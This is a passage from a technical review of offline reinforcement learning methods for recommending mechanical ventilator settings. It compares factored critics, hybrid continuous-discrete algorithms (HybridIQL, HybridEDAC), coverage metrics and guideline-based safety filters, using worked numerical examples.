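If $\tau$ is 0.3 and the most common action has a probability of 20%, the rule excludes any action with a probability below 6%. It would exclude PEEP 5 with 40% oxygen for the severely ill, as long as the model's probabilities are right. Those probabilities will be least reliable for unusual patients, who have few similar cases in the data.

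Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2025), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, added a measure of confidence to deep Q-learning using conformal prediction, which calibrates a model's uncertainty on held-out cases. This method usually guarantees that a set of predicted options contains the recorded one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. They report recommendations within clinically safe ranges and better 90-day survival than the methods they compared it with. A clinician could see when a recommendation is uncertain, which a list of allowed combinations can't show. But the guarantee holds on average over patients like those in the calibration data, so it can fail for a small group of them.

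### Adding one score per setting

Even 1,870 actions are a lot to learn about one at a time. The binned IntelliLung method therefore uses a factored critic, which gives each setting its own score and adds the scores up:

$$Q(s,a) \approx q_1(s,a_1) + q_2(s,a_2) + \dots + q_6(s,a_6)$$

Every score depends on the whole state, so high PEEP can score well for one patient and badly for another. But for a given patient, the score for PEEP 14 is the same whether oxygen is set to 40% or 80%.

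With the preprint's bins, the network needs only 2 + 7 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 37 outputs. The code multiplies these scores by a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row per allowed combination, to add up the scores for each combination. It does this for two critics, takes the lower of the two values for each combination, and uses the highest of these in the Bellman target. It computes the conservative Q-learning penalty over the same rows, so a combination outside the matrix enters neither the maximum nor the penalty.

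Scoring each setting separately lets patients with different combinations of settings contribute to the same scores. If 1.25 million hours were spread evenly, each of the 1,870 combinations would have about 670 hours, while each of the 7 bins for respiratory rate would have about 179,000. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hours, an error of 0.5 in a combination's score would correspond to an error of about 0.03 in a bin's score.

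That reduces the overestimation described earlier, where picking the best of 1,870 equally good actions inflated the estimate by 1.7. In volume control, the factored critic separately picks the best of 7 rates, 9 volumes, 6 PEEP bins and 4 oxygen bins. The expected maxima of the errors add up to about 5.1 standard deviations, but each standard deviation is now only 0.03, so the total is about 0.15. These numbers are rough because the hours are spread very unevenly and neighbouring hours of one stay are not independent, but the reduction is clear enough. However, the critic can no longer represent an effect that depends on two settings together.

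### When the sum is exact

There is a case in which adding scores loses nothing. Suppose the patient's state splits into parts $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and setting $k$ affects only part $k$. Suppose also that the reward is a sum of one term per part, and that the policy chooses each setting by looking only at its own part:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_k P_k(z'_k \mid z_k, a_k), \qquad r(s,a) = \sum_k r_k(z_k,a_k), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \prod_k \pi_k(a_k \mid z_k)$$

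The problem then splits into $K$ separate problems. The reward for the first hour is a sum over these parts by assumption. Each part changes independently of the others, so the expected reward for every later hour of the stay is also a sum. Q-values are discounted totals of these rewards, so they are sums too, and the factored critic has no bias.

Ventilator settings don't act on the lungs independently. PEEP and inspired oxygen both affect blood oxygen, and carbon dioxide removal depends roughly on the respiratory rate times the part of each breath that reaches working air sacs. If a patient takes 420 ml breaths and 150 ml of each doesn't reach working air sacs, 20 breaths a minute deliver 5.4 litres of useful gas. Raising the rate to 24 adds 1.1 litres, and raising the breath to 490 ml adds 1.4. Doing both adds 2.8 litres, 0.3 more than the sum of the separate effects. Ignoring that difference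 introduces only a small error, so a factored critic could still work here.

The reward can create a larger error. In the preprint's scheme, getting carbon dioxide below its limit earns 2 of 12 points, or 0.17. If either a higher breathing rate or a larger breath is enough on its own, doing both still earns 0.17. A critic trained only on the separate changes adds their rewards and estimates 0.33. It would recommend both changes, giving the patient a larger breath than needed.

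*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (2025) uses causal inference to study weaker conditions, in which the state and the reward don't split into parts but the effects of the separate actions don't interact. Heart, lungs and blood chemistry may then influence one another, as they do in a patient, provided that the effect of changing PEEP doesn't depend on the oxygen setting. This is more realistic, but it still rules out the interactions described above. The analysis also assumes no unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome, and hospital records rarely meet that assumption.

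A biased critic can still lead to a good policy, because it only has to rank the best action first. If raising PEEP helps, raising oxygen helps, and doing both helps more than the sum, a factored critic gets the size of the benefit wrong but still picks the right combination. It can pick the wrong combination when two settings are safe separately but dangerous together.

### Three harmless pairs and a dangerous one

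Take a group of severely ill patients who need either high PEEP or plenty of oxygen. With one or the other they do equally well, and with neither they run dangerously short of oxygen. Clinicians know this and never try the fourth pair. In this invented example the true values are:

| | 40% oxygen | 80% oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| PEEP 5 | −10 (never given) | 0 |
| PEEP 14 | 0 | 0 |

A factored critic has one score for each PEEP level and one for each oxygen level. For any such critic, the four sums obey

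$$Q(5,40) = Q(5,80) + Q(14,40) - Q(14,80)$$

The three observed pairs all have a value of 0, so the critic's value for the unseen pair is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. More records of the observed pairs wouldn't correct this estimate, because they would only make the critic fit the zeros more exactly.

The result is worse if PEEP 14 with 80% oxygen is slightly harmful, worth −1, because the patient gets more of both than necessary. The predicted value of the unseen pair then becomes 0 + 0 − (−1) = +1, the highest of the four, so the algorithm would choose it even though it is the only pair that could kill the patient.

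Conservative Q-learning normally lowers the value of an action that clinicians never took, but it can do little of this when the critic scores each setting separately. By the same equation, the unseen pair's value can fall only if one of the observed values moves away from what the records support. A critic with a separate value for every pair could lower the dangerous pair's value without changing the others.

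The argument for combining the factored critic with the restricted list is that if no patient in the data received PEEP 5 with 40% oxygen, the algorithm can't select that pair, whatever its scores add up to. But mildly ill patients in any real hospital do receive that pair, so it stays on the list for everyone, and its value for the severely ill comes from the misleading sum. Only a filter that takes the patient's state into account would remove it for them.

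A few bad outcomes in the records don't help much either. Suppose the dangerous pair, with a true value of −10, appears in 1% of the hours in this group, and the other three pairs, each with a true value of 0, split the remaining hours equally. A factored critic fitted by least squares gives the dangerous pair about −0.8 and the others between −0.3 and +0.3. The dangerous pair still ranks last, but it is only about half a point below the next-lowest pair, when the true gap is ten points. Ordinary estimation noise could erase that difference.

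### Which of the two does the work?

The revised IntelliLung paper compares the full binned method with a version that has the factored critic but no restriction on combinations. According to the summary, Yousuf and colleagues found that the two performed about equally, and that most of the gain in policy coverage over plain conservative Q-learning came from the factored critic rather than the restriction. They also tried raising $\alpha$, which improved coverage but lowered estimated return so much that the factored critic was the better option.

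This probably doesn't contradict the argument that factoring needs the restriction. Coverage is an average over many hours, so it may hardly change if a policy picks a terrible combination once in ten thousand decisions. The list of allowed combinations also doesn't stop a policy from recommending common combinations for the wrong patients, and these may make up most of the unsupported choices. The restriction is an easy safeguard against combinations that nobody used, and a count of such recommendations would show its value better than an average.

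The comparison also doesn't show whether the factored critic's values are right. Less noise makes the policy stray less from the data, which alone could raise its coverage. A test of the bias would have to compare the critic's ranking of interacting pairs of settings, such as PEEP and oxygen in severe ARDS, with the outcomes of patients who received each pair.

In the abstract of the revised paper, Yousuf and colleagues credit the restricted list and the factored critic with making six settings manageable. But there are options between one score per setting and one per combination. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* uses value functions that each cover part of the action and fits them into existing algorithms, including a batch-constrained one. For a ventilator, a natural choice would be to score PEEP and oxygen as a pair and everything else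 separately. This would replace 6 + 4 outputs with 24, raising the critic's total from 37 to 51. The dangerous pair would then have its own score, which the conservative penalty could lower without changing the other three. However, there would be less data for each PEEP–oxygen pair, and somebody would have to decide in advance which settings interact strongly enough to be scored together.

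## Second view: learn directly on mixed continuous and categorical settings

For a bin such as "PEEP 8 to 12", the critic estimates how patients fared on average across all the settings clinicians used within it. When a clinician or a fixed rule then picks a number from the bin, the critic has no separate estimate for that number. If clinicians mostly used 8 and 10 and the rule picks 11, the patient receives a setting that had little influence on the estimate.

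In the June 2025 preprint, Yousuf and colleagues argue that this conversion changes the policy after training, and that earlier ventilation studies had not addressed the problem. They propose replacing the bins with a hybrid action space, in which the mode remains a category and the other five settings are continuous numbers. A policy can then directly recommend volume control with a tidal volume of 6.3 ml/kg and a PEEP of 9. The numbers still need rounding to steps the ventilator accepts, but rounding usually changes them much less than binning does.

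### A hybrid soft actor-critic

Continuous settings usually call for an actor, the second network described earlier, which shifts its settings in whatever direction raises the critic's value. The ventilation mode is categorical, with nothing between volume control and pressure control, so the actor has no direction in which to shift it. *Balancing Therapeutic Effect and Safety in Ventilator Parameter Recommendation* (Zhang, Qiu and Tan, 2024) used only continuous settings, according to the preprint.

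Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2022) included both kinds in *A Model-Based Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Optimal Ventilator Settings*. In soft actor-critic, the actor earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s,a) + \lambda\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\,\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. For categorical settings, Chen and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax, which during training replaces the choice of a single category with a random blend that can shift gradually, such as 0.8 of one category and 0.2 of another.

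Yousuf and colleagues object that the blend adds avoidable noise to the updates. With only two modes, a program can average over both without a random draw. If the actor gives volume control a probability of 70%, and the critic assigns −5 to volume control and −4 to the other mode, the average is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−4) = −4.7.

Their more serious objection is that soft actor-critic lacks the protection against overestimation that offline methods have. Its entropy bonus helps programs that keep collecting data, because it makes them try more actions. On a fixed set of records, it only brings more unrecorded settings into the Bellman target.

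This worry is based on the algorithm's design, because the preprint's comparisons don't include the program by Chen and colleagues. It is still reasonable, because Double DQN also had no such protection, and on ventilator records it produced average returns above the highest possible value.

### HybridIQL: copy the better recorded choices

HybridIQL deals with overestimation by evaluating the critic only at settings that clinicians used. It adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

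Ordinary Q-learning needs the highest value over all possible actions in the next state. IQL replaces that maximum with $V(s)$, the output of a separate network that estimates how well a patient in state $s$ does under the better of the clinicians' recorded choices. The network learns by minimising a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

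Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The result is called an expectile, which is the ordinary mean when $\tau = 0.5$. The preprint uses $\tau = 0.8$, so an error counts four times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high. This pushes $V$ towards the values of the better actions.

Suppose clinicians treated similar patients in two ways, equally often, and the critic assigns these treatments values of −6 and −4. The mean is −5. With $\tau = 0.8$ the expectile is −4.4, and with $\tau = 0.99$ it is −4.02, almost the maximum. If only one clinician in ten chose the better treatment, the expectile at 0.8 drops to −5.4. A rare treatment with a high estimated value therefore has less influence than in ordinary Q-learning, where it can determine the maximum even if it appears on the list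 only once.

The critic then learns from the target

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

which contains no action except the recorded one. An untested combination can't inflate it. Overestimation hasn't disappeared completely, though. The lopsided error still favours lucky results from a few patients, and a higher $\tau$ makes this worse.

The last step is to train the policy by weighted imitation. The program raises the probability of each recorded action, and it does so more strongly for actions that beat $V$:

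$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \min\!\big(e^{\beta (Q(s,a)-V(s))},\,100\big)$$

The preprint sets $\beta$ to 100, and its printed code caps the weight at 100. An action reaches the cap when its value is only 0.046 above $V$. At 0.046 below $V$, its weight is 0.01, ten thousand times smaller. A single hour with the heart rate out of range lowers the preprint's reward by 0.083, nearly twice that margin. HybridIQL therefore comes close to copying the recorded choices that the critic rates above $V$ and ignoring the rest.

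Estimation errors can easily flip such a switch. An error of 0.1 in the critic's values would be very small for a return of around −7, but the program may then copy the wrong clinicians. It still copies something that a clinician did, which limits the damage. A machine-written summary of the paper's revised version gives $\beta = 5$ for IQL with bins. With that value and the same cap, an action would need an advantage of 0.92 to reach full weight.

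### Adding a category to five numbers

Imitation needs the probability of a complete action, and an action now mixes a category with continuous numbers. HybridIQL adds their log-likelihoods:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_d(m \mid s) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log \mathcal{N}\big(a_k;\ \mu_k(s),\ \sigma_k\big)$$

The first term is the probability of the ventilation mode $m$. The other five come from normal distributions, one for each continuous setting. The centre $\mu_k(s)$ depends on the patient's state, but in the printed code the spread $\sigma_k$ is the same for every patient.

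Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the settings are independent given the patient's state. *Continuous-Discrete Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Control in Robotics* (2020) uses the same sum and states this assumption. PEEP and oxygen can still rise together in sicker patients, because both centres depend on the state. But for a given state, HybridIQL recommends the same respiratory rate with volume control as with pressure control.

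The critic takes the complete combination of settings as input, so unlike the factored critic it can learn that low PEEP is dangerous only with low oxygen. But the policy must turn what the critic has learned into six separate choices. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* reports that treating the parts of an action as independent often produces incoherent or invalid combinations when the parts need to fit together. That paper studies discrete actions, but HybridIQL's policy makes the same independence assumption.

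A normal distribution also has only one peak. Suppose clinicians test at the bedside whether collapsed lung can reopen, and give a PEEP of 14 to the half of patients in whom it can and 5 to the others. If the recorded state doesn't distinguish the two halves, and both choices score equally well, the distribution centres on 9.5. That pressure is too low for half the patients and too high for the rest, and none of them received it, even though the method is designed to stay with recorded actions. A binned policy would recommend either 5 or 14 and be right for half the group.

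Machine-learning researchers know this weakness well. *AlignIQL* (2024) states that the single-peaked distribution in IQL is unlikely to match complex recorded behaviour and suggests more flexible models. Wang, Jin and Montana found that methods which assume one typical behaviour do worse when the data contain several. Their method separates the behaviours, estimates which has the best expected return and imitates only that one. In the PEEP example, their method would avoid 9.5 but would still give half of the patients the wrong pressure, because the missing information is about the patients.

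Bins also let a program compute the penalty in conservative Q-learning exactly, as a sum over all 1,870 actions. With five continuous settings, the sum becomes an integral that the program has to approximate from samples. *Action-Quantized Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Skill Learning* (2023) attributes the poor results of several offline methods to such approximations, especially on data where behaviour varies little, and reports that well-chosen bins can help. Intensive-care records may be similar, because clinicians have strong habits. The same paper warns that naive bins make the number of combinations grow very quickly, as the ventilator studies found.

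### HybridEDAC: take the lowest of several estimates

HybridEDAC evaluates unrecorded actions but assigns lower values to those for which its critics' estimates differ widely. It builds on EDAC, which An, Moon and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021). EDAC is soft actor-critic with a larger group of critics instead of the usual two. The critics learn from the same records but start from different random values. Their estimates end up close together where data are plentiful, but differ where data are scarce because each critic extrapolates differently.

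The Bellman target and the actor both use the lowest of the critics' estimates. If the estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of $N$ is on average $\sigma m_N$ below their mean, where $m_N$ is the same factor as in the earlier overestimate from picking the best of many noisy values. The revised version uses 25 critics, according to the summary, and $m_{25}$ is about 1.97. Taking the minimum therefore lowers the value by about 0.2 for a common combination of settings with $\sigma = 0.1$, and by almost 1 for a rare one with $\sigma = 0.5$.

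Conservative Q-learning lowers an action's estimated value when the action is rare in the records relative to how high that estimate is, whereas HybridEDAC lowers it only when the critics' estimates differ. An unfamiliar setting therefore keeps its value if the critics can predict its effect from similar cases, which gives the policy more freedom to improve on clinicians' habits.

The danger is that all the critics make the same mistake. In the earlier tidal-volume example, a critic that continued the slope beyond the records valued 3 ml/kg at −4.4, better than the −5.0 it gave to 6. If every critic continues the same slope, they agree on −4.4 and the minimum offers no protection. EDAC therefore adds a term that penalises critics whose slopes point the same way:

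$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(Q_i(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \frac{\eta}{N-1} \sum_{i \ne j} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

Here $g_i$ is the direction in which critic $i$'s value rises fastest as the settings change, and $\langle g_i, g_j \rangle$ is largest when the two critics' directions match. Suppose the term makes one critic slope slightly the other way, so that it gives 3 ml/kg a value of −5.3. The minimum is now −5.3, and the actor no longer gains by moving from 6 to 3 ml/kg.

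The coefficient $\eta$ is hard to set because the term it weights rewards disagreement among the critics, while the rest of the loss pulls them towards the same target. Yousuf and colleagues kept $\eta$ at 0.1 because the critics' loss could otherwise grow without limit. They describe HybridEDAC as sensitive to its tuning, whereas HybridIQL tolerated a wide range of hyperparameter values. The summary of the revised paper reports the same contrast across 162 configurations, with HybridEDAC's results varying widely.

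The diversity term also doesn't act directly on the ventilation mode, because it needs a slope and the mode, which enters the critic as a pair of zeros and ones, has none. The critics' estimates for switching modes can therefore be too similar, even though the records may have few comparable patients. Yousuf and colleagues mention that a different encoding would allow slopes for the mode, but they found that training worked without it.

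HybridEDAC keeps the entropy bonus, with separate targets for the continuous and categorical settings. The target for the mode is 0.3, which is the entropy of a policy that gives one mode a probability of 91% and the other 9%. An even split would have an entropy of 0.69. The policy can therefore favour one mode fairly strongly, though the bonus discourages it from giving that mode all the probability.

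### What the coverage score measures

To compare how far these policies stray from the records, Yousuf and colleagues fitted a model $p_\theta$ to the recorded pairs of states and actions and computed policy coverage:

$$d^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log p_\theta(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

For each recorded state, the program finds the action the policy would choose and computes its log-likelihood under the model. It then averages these values across states. The scores can be positive because a narrow normal distribution has a density above 1 near its centre.

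The preprint's model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. In the printed code, the network takes in the patient's state and the action, and returns a normal distribution for each continuous setting and probabilities for the two modes. The score is high when the returned distribution fits the input action. Because the network was trained only on clinicians' choices, it should rebuild familiar state-action pairs well and unfamiliar ones poorly.

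That is a standard way to detect anomalies, but it doesn't give the probability of an action for a particular patient, $p(a \mid s)$. A network that copied its input perfectly would give every action a high score, however absurd. The very low scores for some policies show that this network doesn't simply copy its input, although it could still reconstruct some bad combinations quite well.

The preprint also lists scores for the five continuous settings:

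| Setting | HybridIQL | Binned method (FactoredCQL) | HybridEDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 4.37 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| Tidal volume | −11.77 | −70.74 | −167.77 |
| Driving pressure | 3.74 | −18.04 | −4.99 |
| PEEP | 3.00 | −29.89 | −8.76 |
| Inspired oxygen | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Overall score | −0.38 | −28.53 | −38.13 |

Removing the bins isn't enough to keep a policy close to the records. HybridEDAC has the highest estimated return but the lowest overall coverage. HybridIQL stays close to the records mainly because it learns by imitation.

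The overall scores are near the averages of the five settings, so four good scores can obscure a bad one. HybridIQL's overall score of −0.38 looks almost perfect, yet its score for tidal volume is −11.77. HybridEDAC's poor result comes almost entirely from tidal volume. Without that setting, its average is −1.9, compared with −10.7 for the binned method, which reverses their order.

Tidal volume is an awkward basis for the ranking because the preprint's comparisons didn't mask it under pressure control, and the score apparently counts it during those hours. A policy could therefore lose many points for a tidal volume setting that the ventilator wouldn't use.

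Yousuf and colleagues also used the coverage score to help select the policies. For each algorithm, they took the 10% of saved versions with the best coverage and chose the one with the highest estimated return. This is a sensible precaution, but it somewhat inflates the reported coverage for all three methods.

### From a bin back to a number

To measure the effect of conversion, Yousuf and colleagues took HybridIQL's recommendations, sorted them into the clinicians' bins, and converted the bins back into numbers in four ways. The "bin mode" in their test is the most common value in the bin, not the ventilation mode.

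| How the number is chosen | Coverage in the June 2025 preprint |
|---|---|
| No conversion | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the bin | −35.99 |
| Random draw from a normal distribution around the most common value | −262.21 |
| Mean of the bin | −618.84 |
| Random draw, every value in the bin equally likely | −2452.91 |

Even the best rule lowers HybridIQL's score by about 36 units, to roughly the level of HybridEDAC. Drawing a value at random with equal chances does about 68 times as badly as using the most common value.

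Clinicians' use of round numbers likely explains the order. In the bin from 4 to 8 cmH2O, most clinicians may set PEEP to 5 and some to 6. The most common value is then 5, which many patients received. The mean might be 5.2, which nobody uses, and a random draw could give 7.37.

For the revised version, according to the summary, Yousuf and colleagues measured coverage differently, by fitting a model of the clinicians' policy and scoring each action under it. The most common value scored −0.62 and the random draw −1.26. The two rules rank in the same order as before, but the gap between them has shrunk from about 2,417 units to 0.64. If the units are natural logarithms, the random draw is typically about half as likely as the most common value, a modest difference. The summary doesn't include a score for the policy without conversion, so we can't tell how much of the −0.62 comes from the bins.

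Clinicians can't use this quantity to judge how far is too far, because it changes so much with the choice of model. The preprint's large numbers are therefore weak evidence that conversion causes a large clinical change, though both versions support using the most common value if a conversion is necessary.

### One unit of PEEP can cost 50 points

The preprint's numbers are so large because of how a normal distribution treats distance. Compared with its centre $\mu$, a value $a$ loses

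$$\log p(\mu) - \log p(a) = \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose clinicians usually set PEEP to 5 cmH2O for a certain kind of patient, and the fitted model matches this habit so closely that its standard deviation is 0.1 cmH2O. The log-likelihood of a recommendation of 6 is then (1/0.1)²/2 = 50 lower than that of 5, which makes 6 about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely under the model. However, the difference may be slight for the patient, and clinicians routinely make changes of that size.

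If the model's standard deviation were 1, the penalty for the same change would be half a unit. The penalty depends on how much clinicians' settings vary, or on the model's estimate of that variation. Suppose inspired oxygen varies more, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around 40%. The penalty for raising it to 80% is then only 2 units, although doubling a patient's oxygen is a much bigger intervention than adding 1 cmH2O of PEEP.

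The preprint's model seems to use extremely narrow distributions for some settings. Its score of 4.27 for inspired oxygen requires a typical standard deviation of about 0.006 or less on the network's scale. With distributions this narrow, the choice between 5 and 5.2 can change the score a great deal.

The conversion test is consistent with this explanation. With a centre of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 5.2 receives a penalty of 2 units. A random draw between 4 and 8 receives an average penalty of about 117 units, even though no value in the bin is more than 3 cmH2O from 5. Clinicians chose these bins to group values they regard as similar enough.

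The average can also hide large losses in individual hours. A policy that loses 36 units every hour gets the same score as one that matches the clinicians in 99 hours out of 100 and loses 3,600 in the remaining one. The first policy may differ from the clinicians only in harmless rounding, while the second might put a patient at risk. Reporting the share of hours that score below some threshold, or the scores in the worst 1% of hours, would distinguish the two.

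A higher coverage score isn't always better, either. If clinicians' choices follow a normal distribution, their average score is half a unit per setting below the score at the distribution's centre, so a policy that always recommends the most typical value has higher coverage than the clinicians. This may explain why, according to the summary of the revised paper, HybridIQL had higher coverage than the clinicians when Yousuf and colleagues trained it on eICU and HiRID and tested it on MIMIC-IV. Some of the clinicians' variation is presumably noise, but some of it is adjustment to things they can see that aren't in the records.

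### Why a small change can still upset the critic

A small change in a ventilator setting can greatly change a neural network's output even when it makes little difference to the patient. If nearly every similar patient in the records had a PEEP of 5, the training data determine the critic's estimate for a PEEP of 5 but barely constrain its estimate for 5.6. The network includes no model of lung physiology that would keep the two estimates close.

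The preprint contains direct evidence of this. Yousuf and colleagues tried to estimate the return of the converted policies with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates from past records the return a new policy would obtain. It trains a critic on the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

and so evaluates the network at the new policy's setting in every hour, which lets errors build up over the stay. For three of the four conversions, FQE either greatly overestimated the return or diverged, meaning that its estimates never settled. It worked only with the most common value in each bin.

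This result is more convincing than the coverage scores because it doesn't depend on how narrow a fitted distribution is. The converted settings made the value estimates useless, so we can't tell from these records and this method whether those settings would have harmed patients.

The random draws also imitate bedside practice poorly. Yousuf and colleagues included the uniform draw to represent the range of real choices, but they acknowledge that a clinician would choose a value within the bin based on the patient's oxygen saturation or blood pH. A clinician would also pick a whole number such as 5 or 6, and hardly ever 7.37. Such choices are probably closer to the records than random draws are. However, the preprint warns that showing a clinician a bin may steer them towards a worse value inside it, and nobody has measured the size of that effect.

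The conversion test is also limited because it puts a policy that learned on continuous settings through bins it never trained with. A fairer comparison would train the same algorithm once with bins and once without. According to the summary, the revised version includes such a comparison, in which IQL with bins had a lower estimated return and lower coverage than HybridIQL. This supports the second view better than the conversion test does, but the summary doesn't give the sizes of the differences, and the coverage result has the weaknesses described above.

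Treating every unfamiliar setting as a fault also has a drawback. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing methods for discouraging all out-of-distribution actions alike, because this keeps them from generalising beyond mediocre data.

HybridEDAC's critics could help identify which unfamiliar settings have unreliable value estimates. If 25 critics give almost the same value to PEEP 5 and PEEP 6, then 6 is probably rare in the records because of clinicians' rigid habits, and the estimate may be usable. If their values for 6 vary widely, the policy has moved to a setting whose effect can't be determined from the records. This check can fail when all the critics extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement should count for less the further a setting is from those clinicians have used.

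## Third view: add limits that do not come from the records

A policy can stay close to the records and still harm patients, because closeness only means that clinicians often did the same thing. If most clinicians at a hospital gave patients with stiff lungs breaths that were too large, a policy that copies them gets a high coverage score because the records contain many examples of those breaths. Several research groups therefore add limits from outside the records, such as clinical guidelines or tests on simulated patients.

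### Poor practice in the data

Clinicians often depart from lung-protective ventilation. The 37–42% adherence figure that Yu and colleagues quote comes from a study of ARDS, the disease in which the trial evidence for small breaths is strong. In their June 2025 preprint, Yousuf and colleagues write that clinicians worldwide follow protective protocols poorly, citing a survey of intensive-care units in 50 countries. Because their own methods may repeat unsafe actions from the records, they plan to look for such actions with clinicians and to build in ventilation guidelines. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* describes how suboptimal treatment can dominate the data in medical records more generally.

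Offline reinforcement learning tries to pick out the better choices in the records, so the policy doesn't simply copy poor practice. If 40% of patients received protective settings, there are many good examples to learn from. But the reward has to reflect the harm that poor settings cause. The range reward in the IntelliLung preprint uses seven measurements of blood gases, blood pressure and heart rate, and none of them shows how far the lung is stretched.

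Suppose a patient's carbon dioxide is 57 mmHg, just above the limit of 55. Increasing each breath from 6 to 10 ml/kg brings it into range and earns 2 of the 12 points, or 0.17, within the hour. If the larger breaths injure the lung, the harm appears days later as extra time on the ventilator, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened to the patient. The critic therefore learns from much better evidence of the benefit than of the harm.

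Which settings are common also depends on the hospital. Yu and colleagues found that intensive-care doctors in Aachen often set PEEP between 9 and 13 cmH2O, while the researchers' policy, trained on American records, mostly chose 5 to 10. A coverage score can't show which hospital's settings are right.

### Guideline rules

den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, wrote ventilation guidelines into a learning program by hand and tested it on the MIMIC-III database. Rules about settings act as a filter, so the program can't select a forbidden action. Rules about the patient's condition change the reward, which favours conditions that the guidelines describe as desirable.

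The program can apply the filter to a finished policy or during learning. With $G(s)$ for the actions that the guidelines permit in state $s$, the two versions are

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in G(s)} Q(s,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in G(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose that raising PEEP now leads to a state in which the best action is worth −3 but is forbidden, and the best permitted action is worth −6. Raising oxygen instead leads to a state in which the best permitted action is worth −5. If the filter only acts on the finished policy, the critic's estimate for raising PEEP is still based on the −3, so the policy raises PEEP and then can get only −6. With the filter in the training target, the estimates are based on −6 for PEEP and −5 for oxygen, so the policy raises oxygen. Filtering the target also keeps overestimated values of forbidden actions out of it.

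Both versions chose permitted actions more often than the unfiltered program, with a limited reduction in estimated return. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because den Hengst and colleagues measured safety as the probability of choosing an action that the guidelines permit, which a strict filter raises by design. Some of the estimated returns were also based on few recorded patients, because the learned policies often differed from what clinicians did.

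Changing the reward did not help. In general, other terms can outweigh a reward or penalty. A penalty of 0.1 an hour for breaths above 8 ml/kg would be too small in the carbon dioxide example, where the larger breath earns 0.17. A penalty of 0.2 would be large enough there, but somebody has to set its size against every other term in the reward. A filter avoids this balancing but allows no exceptions.

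A separate limit on total danger lies between a penalty and a filter. It usually has the form

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is a cost for dangerous conditions at step $t$ and $d$ is the most the policy may accumulate. No amount of reward can justify going over $d$. However, the limit applies to an average, so some patients can exceed it if others stay well below.

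In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan and colleagues used a safety cost based on medical knowledge for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They added it because the records might contain unsafe treatments, and combined it with a method that keeps the policy near the data. They estimated that mortality under their policy would be 78% lower than under clinicians' decisions. In the ARMA trial, smaller breaths reduced mortality by about 22% in relative terms. The 78% estimate, which comes from old records, probably reflects estimation error more than better treatment.

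### When a rule doesn't fit the patient

A rule that is right on average can be wrong for an individual patient. The earlier 70 kg patient with a compliance of 21 ml/cmH2O has a driving pressure of 20 cmH2O at the standard 6 ml/kg, so a rule about volume alone would allow an excessive pressure.

A second rule could cap driving pressure at 15 cmH2O. The largest permitted breath is then 15 × 21 = 315 ml, or 4.5 ml/kg. If 150 ml of each breath doesn't reach working air sacs, 165 ml is useful, and the patient needs 33 breaths a minute to keep the same 5.4 litres of useful gas. A third rule that capped the rate at 30 would rule out that rate. A filter that enforced all these requirements would have no permitted action left, so its designers must decide in advance which one to relax. Clinicians often accept some extra carbon dioxide to protect the lungs, and designers would have to write that priority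 into the program.

*The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* proposes limits that depend on the patient and on several settings at once. These limits are modelled on the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can operate. Engineers calculate the flight envelope, check it in simulation, and then explore its edges in test flights that start from a known safe point.

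Flexible limits answer the objection that one number can't suit everyone, but safe limits are harder to find for patients than for aircraft. Test results for one aircraft apply to others of the same design, whereas each patient's lungs differ and change overnight, and a doctor can't try increasingly dangerous settings on a patient to find out where harm begins. Flexible limits also depend on a correct assessment of the patient, and clinicians in the LIVE trial sometimes got this wrong.

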